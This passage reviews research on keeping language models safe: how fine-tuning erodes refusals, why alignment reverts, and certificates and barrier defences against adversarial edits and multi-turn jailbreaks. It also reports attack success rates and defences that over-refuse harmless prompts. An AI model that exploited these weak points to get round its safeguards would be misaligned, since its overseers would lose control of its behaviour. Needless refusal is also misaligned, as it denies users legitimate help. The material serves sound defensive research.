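To locate the change, they computed the largest eigenvalue of F separately for each weight matrix. In the output matrix of the last layer's fully connected block, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They also tracked the refusal margin, the gap in score between the top word that begins a refusal and the top word that begins compliance. After fine-tuning, the refusal words' scores still rose through the late layers, but the compliance words' scores rose higher.

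Copying the last layer's activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the model computes its next-token scores directly from the last layer's output, so copying that output would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage was. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is stronger evidence, and it is consistent with the rise in curvature in the last layer.

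### Holding weights and activations in place

A change in one layer's output has two sources. If the layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes these by Δh and ΔW, the product changes by

W·Δh + ΔW·h + ΔW·Δh

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* that one must limit both the change in weights (ΔW) and the change in activations (Δh). For a fixed prompt, activations can change only if an earlier layer has changed, so a tight limit on weight changes in every layer would be enough, but it would also prevent most learning. A limit on activation changes alone covers only the prompts used to enforce it.

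Their method limits how fine-tuning can change one weight matrix in each fully connected block. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model, record the inputs to that matrix, and find the directions in which these inputs have almost no component. Fine-tuning may change the matrix only in those directions, so its output on the recorded inputs stays almost the same. This no longer holds if earlier layers start to produce different inputs, so the training loss also includes a penalty that keeps features associated with refusals near their original values on harmful prompts. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as combinations of a few features.

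Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, news classification and school mathematics. A classifier judged whether responses to unseen malicious prompts were unsafe. The table gives the average percentage it marked as unsafe, with task accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best earlier defence | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 (85.0) | 18.9 (78.1) | 10.8 (85.1) |
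| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 (87.2) | 17.6 (73.8) | 9.8 (87.8) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 (85.8) | 33.7 (74.3) | 24.2 (85.6) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 (90.7) | 19.7 (84.0) | 10.1 (91.6) |

Either constraint alone also beat most of the earlier defences. The protection weakened under harder conditions. When half of Llama-2-7B's fine-tuning data were harmful, 30.8% of its responses were unsafe with the constrained method, compared with 82.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the constrained method's figure reached 68%. The tests used explicit harmful prompts, so they don't show how well the method works against more sophisticated jailbreaks.

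### Behaviour that resists or returns

Pretrained models tend to keep their original behaviour when developers align them, and aligned models tend to return to it under further fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this *elasticity* in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. In their experiments, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model was near its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and models with more pretraining data.

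Their explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than alignment. They model training as the compression of several datasets at once. If the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set, adding a little new data worsens the fit to the alignment set about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining set. Their theorem treats the model as fitted to all the data together, so it does not account for the order of training. In practice, a model that trains on refusals last does learn to refuse, so the theorem can describe at most part of what happens.

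*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual examples. It links the return to pretrained behaviour mainly to examples with large gradients, on which the aligned model's predictions are far from the training targets. Tests by Guo and colleagues suggest that removing particular examples can reduce the damage but not prevent it, since even training on their low-conflict sets broke refusals.

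Ji and colleagues also report a rebound, in which more thoroughly aligned models return faster. Simple contraction would also make them return faster. In the single-weight model, a copy that starts 20 away from the new optimum moves 2 in its first step, while one that starts 10 away moves 1. But the copy that started further away stays further away at every later step. If the more aligned model ended up less aligned than the other after the same fine-tuning, that would be stronger evidence of rebound.

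Guo and colleagues' data contain such reversals. Models trained on 256 extra refusal examples initially gave no unsafe answers, but after training on 100 harmless examples, their rate of unsafe answers was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of models without the extra refusal training. This happened in both model families and with two instruction datasets. With 10,000 extra refusal examples, the rate was lower than without them in three of the four cases, so more alignment training doesn't always worsen the return of unsafe answers.

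Refusals can come back just as easily. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% in both model families after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Simply starting the response with an apology reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256 refusals.

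## Certifying language models against adversarial text

Unlike rounding errors, typos and ordinary fine-tuning data, an adversary targets a model's weak points by searching the permitted changes for the one that moves the output most. A guarantee against an adversary therefore has to hold for every permitted change, including ones that random testing would almost never produce.

### Typical and worst-case perturbations

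Suppose a map takes 10,000 numbers, multiplies the first by 10 and halves all the others. A random perturbation of length 1 typically changes the first number by only about 0.01, so the output moves by about 0.51 and the map seems to shrink differences. But a perturbation of length 1 that changes only the first number grows tenfold. Fewer than one in 10¹⁷ random perturbations grows at all, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss this growth.

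If the decision flips when the first output coordinate moves by 1, an adversary can flip it with a perturbation of length 0.1. A random perturbation typically needs a length of about 10, which is 100 times as large. That ratio is the square root of the number of dimensions.

A negative Lyapunov exponent doesn't rule out a direction that an adversary could exploit, because a difference can grow a hundredfold before it decays. The adversary can also choose a prompt whose trajectory nobody measured, or make a change large enough to push the model into a different cycle.

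Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, call a classifier robust at an input if its smallest margin over the whole permitted set of inputs is positive. Software that tries to prove robustness can be wrong, and most benchmarks have no known answers to check it against. The annual verification competition settles some disagreements between verifiers by majority vote. Troxell and colleagues built networks whose robustness they could derive by hand, including convolutional networks that contract so strongly from layer to layer that a small margin is enough for a proof. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

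### Edits are not small steps in embedding space

A Euclidean certificate for a language model covers a ball around the prompt's embeddings. If the radius is 0.5 and the nearest other token embedding is at distance 1, the ball contains no other text, so the certificate doesn't cover even one typo.

Insertions and deletions make the mismatch worse. Inserting a character at the start of a 200-character text is a single edit, but it shifts every later character by one position. If neighbouring characters have embeddings 1 apart, the insertion moves the text by about √200 ≈ 14, whereas replacing one character, also a single edit, moves it by 1.

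An alternative method, which encloses all the permitted edits in a box and follows the box through the network, fails if an adversary may replace any one character. As Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, the box then has to allow every character at every position, so it contains every text of that length. Earlier methods avoided this by allowing only replacements from short lists of synonyms, or by running the first layers separately on every edited text.

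Gaussian smoothing can't be applied directly to text either. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not well defined for tokens from a discrete vocabulary. Noise can be added to the embeddings instead, but the certificate then again covers a ball in embedding space that may contain no other text.

### Certificates in edit distance

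The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Refund" and "refunds" are 1 apart, and "approve" and "improve" are 2 apart. LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, bounds how much one edit can change a classifier's margin. If the bound is G and the margin is g, k edits leave a margin of at least g − kG, so the certified radius is g/G rounded down to a whole number.

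The layers inside the network work with sequences of vectors, so LipsLev needs a version of edit distance for those. Replacing a vector a with b costs ‖a − b‖, inserting or deleting a costs ‖a‖, and the distance is the lowest total cost. G is then a product of three factors:

- the largest cost of one edit after the characters become embeddings
- the sum of the norms of the convolution's weight matrices (one such sum for each convolutional layer)
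- the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights.

For example, an alphabet of two letters could have embeddings a = 1 and b = −1. One edit then moves the embedded text a distance of at most 2. The convolution adds half of each number to a quarter of the next, with zeros beyond the ends of the text, which gives a factor of 0.75. After a ReLU, the network adds up all the positions. One class's score is this total and the other's is its negative, which gives a factor of 2. So G = 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3.

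The text "aaaaa" has a total of 3.75 and a margin of 7.5, so its certified radius is 7.5/3 = 2.5, rounded down to 2. This is a correct but low estimate of the true radius, which is 4 because four edits always leave at least one a, which keeps the total positive.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues train with G at most 1 by dividing each layer's output by its constant, so a margin of 2.7 certifies two edits. The table shows their one-layer networks with the highest certified accuracy at one edit, out of three versions that use different norms. The exhaustive check gives the exact answer by running the network on every text one edit away. Accuracies are in per cent and times are per text.

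| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Exact, 1 edit | LipsLev time | Exhaustive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 62.1 | 0.0097 s | 29 s |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 45.2 | 0.0022 s | 2.3 s |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 92.0 | 0.014 s | 979 s |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 67.4 | 0.0047 s | 130 s |

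LipsLev is about 1,000 to 70,000 times faster than exhaustive checking. An AG-News text can have as many as 85,686 neighbours one edit away, and checking two edits exhaustively took too long on every dataset. LipsLev fails to certify many of the robust decisions on every dataset except Fake-News, where the test covered only 50 texts.

The limit on G also lowers accuracy substantially. On SST-2, the same kind of network reaches 86–89% without it and 63–67% with it, while always giving the more common answer would score 55.7%. When the researchers instead added a strong penalty on G to the training loss, one network reached 55.7% certified accuracy, compared with 7.3% for its counterpart with G fixed at 1. However, it gave almost the same answer to every text, which made it stable but useless as a classifier.

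Longer texts were easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture may also help, since it adds up evidence over positions. In the two-letter example, each additional "a" adds 1.5 to the margin, while the most that one edit can remove stays at 3.

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers. Their tokenizers group characters, so a typo can change several tokens at once, and standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

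### Voting over random word changes

Randomized smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so it can certify a transformer available only through an API. For text, it randomly masks or replaces words instead of adding Gaussian noise. A recent example is *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025.

1. A language model ranks the words by importance and removes the least important ones.
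2. The method picks a random set of the remaining words to keep and replaces the others with synonyms. It does this 1,000 times.
3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The model under test classifies each remaining text, and the most frequent answer wins.

The certificate depends on how often an adversary's words are among those kept. Suppose a text has n words, of which s are kept, and the adversary changes d. The probability that at least one changed word is kept is

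Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Wang and colleagues bound the change in each answer's probability by γΔ, where γ is a stability factor between 0 and 1. The winner can't change as long as its lead over every other answer exceeds 2γΔ.

For a 20-word text with 5 words kept, Δ is 0.25 for one changed word, 0.447 for two and 0.601 for three. If the winner has at least 95% of the probability, after allowing for sampling error, its lead is at least 0.9. With γ = 1, this lead certifies the prediction against up to two changed words. With γ = 0.5 it would certify against up to six, so any value below 1 needs its own justification.

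Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. The table gives the average number of certified word substitutions. RanMASK masks words and leaves them masked, while SelfDenoise has a language model fill in the masks.

| | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

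GSM8K's mathematics problems fit the method because each answer is a single number, which can serve as a class. CluCERT prepares its 1,000 variants about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them. The model must still classify up to 1,000 texts per input.

These radii apply to the shortened text. A change to the original could alter the ranking of the words and so change several words of the shortened text at once. The formula also treats synonym replacements as depending only on the words that were kept, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces too. If the adversary's word has different synonyms from the original, the two sets of random texts can differ even when that word is never kept, and the bound may fail. Plain masking avoids this because it replaces every removed word with the same mask.

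### How far the last hidden state can move

*Beyond Confidence*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), starts at the other end of the network. It asks how far the final hidden state h can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a tolerance ε. If oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ its output embedding and μ the average embedding weighted by these probabilities, the paper's Token Constraint Bound is

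δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ²·‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

The square root is the size of the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to h. The formula assumes that this Jacobian is constant in h, so it is an approximation and doesn't certify anything. An example with ε = 0.1 and two competing tokens whose embeddings are 1 apart shows the error.

| Probability of the top token | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Constraint Bound | 0.28 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
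| True distance at which the change reaches ε | 0.28 | 0.62 | 2.16 |
| Distance at which the top token changes | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

At 0.99, a move well within the supposed bound would change the top token. The last row needs no approximation because scores are linear in h. The exact distance is the gap between two tokens' scores divided by the distance between their embeddings. With many tokens, it is the smallest such value.

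The bound also rates very uncertain predictions as stable. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely and each embedding is at distance 1 from their average, δ is 3.2, even though the slightest move can change the top token. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with varied prompts, δ correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of competing tokens.

Liu, Wang and colleagues set ε to 1 and use δ only for comparisons. δ seems useful for that, since prompts tuned for both accuracy and a high δ had a worst-case accuracy of 65% under small changes, compared with 40% for prompts tuned for perplexity. But an answer with a high δ can still be wrong. For one GSM8K problem, adding the clarification "7 days" raised δ from 8.2 to 47 and lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%.

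Even the exact distance doesn't measure how far a change in the text moves h. That would require a bound on the whole transformer, and the published bounds are far too loose. The distance also applies only to a single next token, while later tokens depend on hidden states at other positions, which the edit may also have changed.

### Staying in an acceptable region

Often it is enough that neither of two conversations becomes harmful, even if they don't match. A set of states is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Forward invariance neither implies incremental stability nor follows from it. Trajectories inside a forward invariant set may separate or even be chaotic, and the two fine-tuned copies in the single-weight example drew together while both left the region where they refused dangerous requests.

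A barrier function b proves invariance in much the same way as a Lyapunov function proves stability. It is positive or zero on the acceptable set and negative outside. In discrete time, it is enough that

b(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)·b(x)

for every state in the set and every permitted input, with α between 0 and 1. If b starts at 1 and α = 0.1, b is still at least 0.35 after ten steps and can never become negative. The state may approach the boundary but can't cross it.

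*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) applies this to conversations in which a user gradually leads a model towards harmful content. One network learns how a hidden state changes with each user message. Another predicts whether the reply to a given message would be unsafe. The barrier is the second network's worst prediction over all plausible next messages. Under the theorem, a conversation stays safe if this worst case is acceptable now and remains so after every plausible message.

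The theorem assumes that both learned networks are accurate and that the maximum over all plausible messages can be computed. Nobody can list all those messages, so training treats the messages in recorded attacks as the worst ones. In use, the defence checks only the message that arrives and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The training conversations came from GPT-3.5-turbo, so the learned dynamics describe that model and not others.

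The defence reduced the success rates of three kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-4o from between 57% and 73% to between 4% and 33%. No attack would succeed if the theorem's conditions held, so the remaining successes show that they don't hold in the real system. On Llama-3-8B, the stricter setting used in those tests also lowered the MMLU score from 66% to 47%, because it blocked harmless questions. A looser setting kept the score at 65% but let more attacks through.

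*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model's hidden states token by token. It trains classifiers to distinguish the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones, and uses the classifiers as barriers. When a state falls on the unsafe side, the method adds the smallest correction that meets a barrier condition, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on a small model. The paper's theorem assumes the method can move the hidden state freely, but the network computes the next state from the text. Even under that assumption, the default α of 0.01 guarantees only that a violation shrinks by about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens.

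In four models, attacks of the kinds used in training succeeded at most 1.3% of the time on new harmful requests. Adaptive attacks, which were optimised against the defended model, succeeded between 2% and 53% of the time, compared with 62% to 74% without the defence. Raising α to 1 on the smallest model reduced the adaptive attacks' success from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless test prompts from 29% to 77%.

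### From fixed answers to free text

Certificates that rely on margins or votes need a list of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and a model may phrase the same refusal in thousands of ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort the responses into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or to group those with the same meaning. Smoothing then certifies the most frequent class but not the wording, and individual responses can still fall into another class.

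The second model makes mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in either direction and labels a share q of responses harmless, the true share is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

If the measured share q is 0.90 and the checker's error rate ε is 0.05, the true share p is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues prove that whenever q is above one half, it is a safe lower estimate of p, even if ε is unknown but below one half. This result assumes that the checker is equally likely to err in either direction. A checker that labels 20% of harmful responses as harmless, and never makes the opposite error, would measure a true harmless share of 45% as 56% and certify the wrong class. The certificate covers changes to an image that accompanies the prompt, while the text stays fixed.

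None of these methods proves that a freely written response stays acceptable under every permitted edit of the prompt. The certificates for text edits cover classification and short fixed answers. The barrier methods apply to open-ended generation, but they rely on learned models of what is safe.

| Method | Changes covered | Output covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev | Character edits | Class | Proved for every edit within the radius |
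| CluCERT | Word substitutions in the shortened text | Class or numerical answer | Statistical, and dependent on γ and the synonyms |
| Smoothing with a checking model | Changes to an image | Class of a free response | Statistical, and dependent on the checker's errors |
| Token Constraint Bound | Shifts of the last hidden state | Next-token probabilities | None, first-order estimate |
| Dialogue barrier | Plausible user messages | Safety of free responses | Conditional on the learned dynamics and predictor |
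| BarrierSteer | Hidden states during generation | Safety of free responses | Local, and conditional on the learned barriers |

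## When a model should respond to a change

The certificates described so far guarantee that a decision stays the same. But if a customer adds that the missing parcel has arrived, a refund agent that still pays out is making the wrong decision, even though its behaviour is consistent. To test for consistent behaviour, the tester has to decide which changes should alter the outcome, and can't determine this from the distance between two trajectories.

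### Close states and matching decisions

If a refund agent rejects every claim with a fraud score above 0.5, two runs with scores of 0.4999 and 0.5001 end in opposite decisions. Similarly, when two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can alter a model's text. Very different wording can also express the same refusal, as in "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this is a request I have to decline".

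A Lipschitz bound can't rule out the sudden switch at 0.5. Brau and colleagues point out that only a classifier's scores can be Lipschitz. The decision jumps at the boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the classifier gives every input the same answer.

Both mismatches occur in language models. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that makes small edits a user could make by accident. A separate model confirmed that the examples shown kept their meaning, but some of these edits still turned right answers into wrong ones. One type of edit, based on easily confused words, changed about fifty answers per model but left every tested model's accuracy almost unchanged.

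Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found that the wording of a model's explanation can change while its behaviour stays the same. They replaced ordinary words in programming problems with obscure technical terms and used embeddings to compare the models' explanations. More than half of the explanations that differed noticeably from the original came with code that still passed the original problem's tests.

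### Images that change while the answer stays the same

A model can also respond too little to a change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and the first 1,000 are the scores for the ImageNet classes. Only these scores determine the predicted class. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores.

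The distance between the outputs is zero here, which a stability test would count as perfect. The classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50, with an error of 29.5% compared with 24.7%. Gradient descent produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for using enough features to predict the label but not for using all the relevant ones.

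Their pictures could differ from the originals by any amount. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same failure inside certified regions. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST until people read a different digit, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested a network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under changes of that size. On 100 images altered by an algorithm, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

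The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right answer never changes within the radius. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while moving the whole digit sideways changes more pixels and leaves it a 3. A certified radius large enough to cover the sideways move therefore also covers the 5, which the network must then read as a 3. Shrinking the radius to exclude the 5 also excludes the sideways move.

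Robust training made this worse, as Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. On digits that people read differently after a few pixels changed, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust networks agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. The certified radii for colour images in earlier sections are much smaller, so they are less likely to contain an image that people would classify differently.

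Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that avoids this problem is as hard as the classification task. Suppose that, under some distance, every image of a 3 were closer to every other 3 than to any other digit, and likewise for all the digits. One labelled example of each digit would then be enough to classify every image, by giving each image the label of its nearest example.

### Language models that keep the old answer

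Medicine provides clear tests because one fact about a patient can reverse a recommendation. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 467 questions written from published prescribing rules. The models averaged 63.6% accuracy on questions about fixed cases and 45.1% on questions from sets in which one change to the patient's details alters the answer. On average, they answered both questions in a linked pair correctly only 20.0% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 48.3%, so newer models may well do better.

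A model can fail a pair because it hasn't learned the rule, so these figures don't measure insensitivity alone. The direction of the errors is more informative. Models gave the right answer in 57.7% of cases where a warning applied but in only 37.1% of cases where it no longer did. When they wrongly kept a warning, their responses included the changed fact 85.6% of the time. For example, one rule reduces the dose of the painkiller tramadol when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. Lingshu-32B's response gave the patient's value as 52 and identified the right option, but its final answer was the dose reduction.

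*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model repeats its original diagnosis after the decisive symptoms have changed. It counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly, to separate insensitivity to the change from ignorance.

Familiar problems have a similar effect. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides in on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. None of the models used extended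 reasoning, which might have improved their scores.

Ismailov and Asanova replaced a key word in programming tasks with its opposite, such as "max" with "min", and ran the resulting code on the original tests. All of the programs should have failed, but only 54% did. The figure rose to about 66% when the researchers also hid the function's name, which still described the old task. Some models may have followed that name on purpose.

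### A system with two answers

With a fixed input, a globally contracting system converges to the same equilibrium from any starting state. As Bullo and colleagues note, this equilibrium moves at most in proportion to a change in the input. The system therefore can't jump from one settled answer to another as the evidence shifts. Applying a threshold to the state can still produce a decision, but when the evidence is nearly balanced, the state lies near the threshold and a little noise can reverse the decision.

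A system that commits to one of several answers needs several stable states, like the gated unit that could hold one bit. This property is called multistability, and a simple example has one variable:

ẋ = x − x³

The system is at rest at −1, 0 and 1. A small gap between two trajectories grows at the rate given by the derivative, 1 − 3x². This rate is −2 at −1 and 1, so gaps shrink there, and +1 at 0, so they grow. It changes sign at x = ±1/√3, or about ±0.577, so nearby trajectories converge outside these two points and separate between them. The table shows the gap between pairs of trajectories over time.

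| Starting states | Time 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 and 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.0006 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.057 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Two states on opposite sides of zero end up 2 apart, however close together they start. No bound on their later distance can shrink to zero with their initial distance, so the system isn't incrementally stable under any metric. The same is true of any continuous system with two stable states, because trajectories that start on opposite sides of the boundary between those states must separate.

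The pair that starts at 0.01 and 0.11 separates for a while but settles on the same answer. In the variable w = 1/x², the equation becomes ẇ = −2(w − 1), so differences in w shrink at rate 2 from the start. This is an example of a general result, which Davydov and Bullo cite, that for any exponentially stable equilibrium, some metric makes the system contract throughout the region from which trajectories reach it. But the guarantee may be weak. For starting states between 0.01 and 1, converting back to ordinary distance gives C = 1,000,000, although gaps actually grow at most about 38-fold.

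### Weaker forms of contraction

*Local contraction* requires the Jacobian condition only inside a region. In the example, the derivative is at most −0.92 between 0.8 and 1.5, and trajectories can't leave this interval because the velocity points inwards at both ends. Davydov and Bullo note that all the usual consequences of contraction hold in a convex region like this, so gaps between trajectories shrink at least as fast as e^(−0.92t), and the interval contains one equilibrium.

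The region also protects the stored answer. At x = 0.8 the velocity is 0.288, so a disturbance that changes the velocity by no more than 0.288 can't push the state out of the region. A steady push of more than 0.385 towards negative values eventually switches the answer, because x − x³ never exceeds 0.385 for positive x. A designer could make deliberate instructions stronger than 0.385 and keep noise below 0.288. Someone has to find such a region for each answer, and the guarantee doesn't show which region a given input leads to.

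*Semicontraction* ignores differences along a chosen subspace. *Dual Seminorms, Ergodic Coefficients and Semicontraction Theory* (De Pasquale, Smith and colleagues, 2022) measures distance with a seminorm, which works like a norm except that it is zero for every difference in that subspace. Suppose two memory cells each keep 0.7 of their own value at every step and add 0.3 of the other's. The difference between the cells shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step, but their sum stays the same. If the sum stores an instruction, the system keeps it, and two runs with different instructions never converge. An error that affects only one cell spreads evenly across both, which halves its effect on that cell.

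The designer has to choose the subspace, and differences inside it must not cause differences in the rest of the state. The distance along the subspace may even grow. An error that raises both cells equally therefore never fades, and neither does the part of a one-cell error that changes the sum.

*Partial contraction* guarantees that trajectories converge to a specified behaviour or surface. In the two-cell system, every run approaches the line on which the cells agree, though different runs may reach different points on it. This suits the two refusals with different wording, because runs could converge to the set of states that lead to a refusal without converging to each other. Using it this way would require a description of that set, which is difficult to produce.

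*Transverse contraction* allows for differences in timing. Manchester and Slotine (2012), in *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle*, study systems that settle into a repeating cycle. Suppose a point circles at constant speed while its distance r from the centre follows ṙ = r − r³. Two runs that start on the unit circle a quarter turn apart stay √2 apart, yet they trace the same path. Transverse contraction therefore requires displacements to shrink only if they are at right angles to the direction of motion, with angles measured in a chosen metric. If this condition holds throughout a bounded, connected region that trajectories enter but never leave, such as the ring between r = 0.8 and r = 1.5, every trajectory there converges to the same cycle. The designer has to supply the region and the metric.

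Suppose two copies of a language model both repeat "is it is it", but one is a word behind. They never match at the same step, even though they produce the same repeating text, so timing matters when comparing them. However, the theorem covers systems that run in continuous time with unchanging inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to text generation.

The property closest to what a behavioural test needs is contraction only along changes that ought not to matter. For a small change δ of that kind, one would require

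‖J(x)δ‖ ≤ ρ‖δ‖, with ρ < 1

and for a change that does matter, a minimum response, ‖J(x)δ‖ ≥ m‖δ‖ with m > 0. Without the minimum, a system that ignores its input would pass. As with semicontraction, an irrelevant change must not become a relevant one at the next step. Even then, the minimum guarantees that the state moves, not that the decision changes correctly.

*Invariant Atoms* (2026) describes learned directions inside language models. These directions respond more to changes of meaning than to paraphrases. On average, this held for new edits as small as replacing "hunting" with "sleeping" in a request about cats, but the response varied from one change of meaning to another.

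### Pairs of inputs as a definition of consistency

One can avoid directions by listing pairs of inputs. Some pairs should get the same decision, and others should get different ones, with the right decision recorded for each input. A model is behaviourally consistent relative to the list if it gives the same decision for both inputs in every pair of the first kind, and the right decision for each input in every pair of the second kind.

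Unlike closeness, this definition identifies models that never respond to a change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model producing generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant. On a two-sided list, such a model would get every matching pair right and every contrasting pair wrong. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the model whose accuracy fell least when patient details changed solved only 11.2% of the linked pairs. Its accuracy fell little because it was low on both kinds of question.

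Listing pairs also allows the same change to matter in one case but not in another. A user's age shouldn't affect the answer to a history question but may affect the dose of a drug. *Position* (2026) proposes training models to respond alike when only the user's background differs, provided that background is irrelevant to the question.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tests how a model's treatment decisions respond when a patient's values are reworded and when they are reversed. It describes difficult treatment choices and rewords the patient's values at five levels, from 20% to 100% of the words. As a control, it reverses the values, so that a patient who preferred treatment A now prefers B. It also repeats the identical text to measure how often the decision changes by chance. Compared with repetition, a model should change its decision no more often after rewording,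 but more often after reversal.

The main objection is that whoever writes the list must already know how the model should behave, and incremental stability was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Tramèr and colleagues' proof means that no general rule for extending the list to all inputs can be easier than the task itself. A finite list is feasible, but it provides no guarantee for inputs outside it, and an adversary would look there.

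People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Hou and colleagues' expert reviewers initially agreed on whether a question was valid in 85.3% of cases, even though every question came from a written rule. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per riddle, then found that some riddles had valid literal solutions and some altered versions had valid inventive ones. In other cases, the right response is disputed. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatment in medical questions and their supporting evidence with a counterfactual one, and the models' answers largely stayed the same. That is a failure only if a model should trust the evidence it is given over its own knowledge.

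A list of irrelevant changes can contradict itself. Lowering a patient's creatinine clearance by 1 mL/min seems irrelevant, but 23 such steps lead from 52 to 29, where the tramadol rule applies. If every step must leave the decision unchanged, only a model that ignores kidney function can comply. The list therefore needs an exception for the step from 30 to 29, because a model that follows the rule has to be sensitive to that step.

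These objections rule out a list of pairs as a general definition of consistent behaviour. They matter less for a narrow task, such as handling refunds or setting drug doses, where written rules already give most of the thresholds and exceptions.
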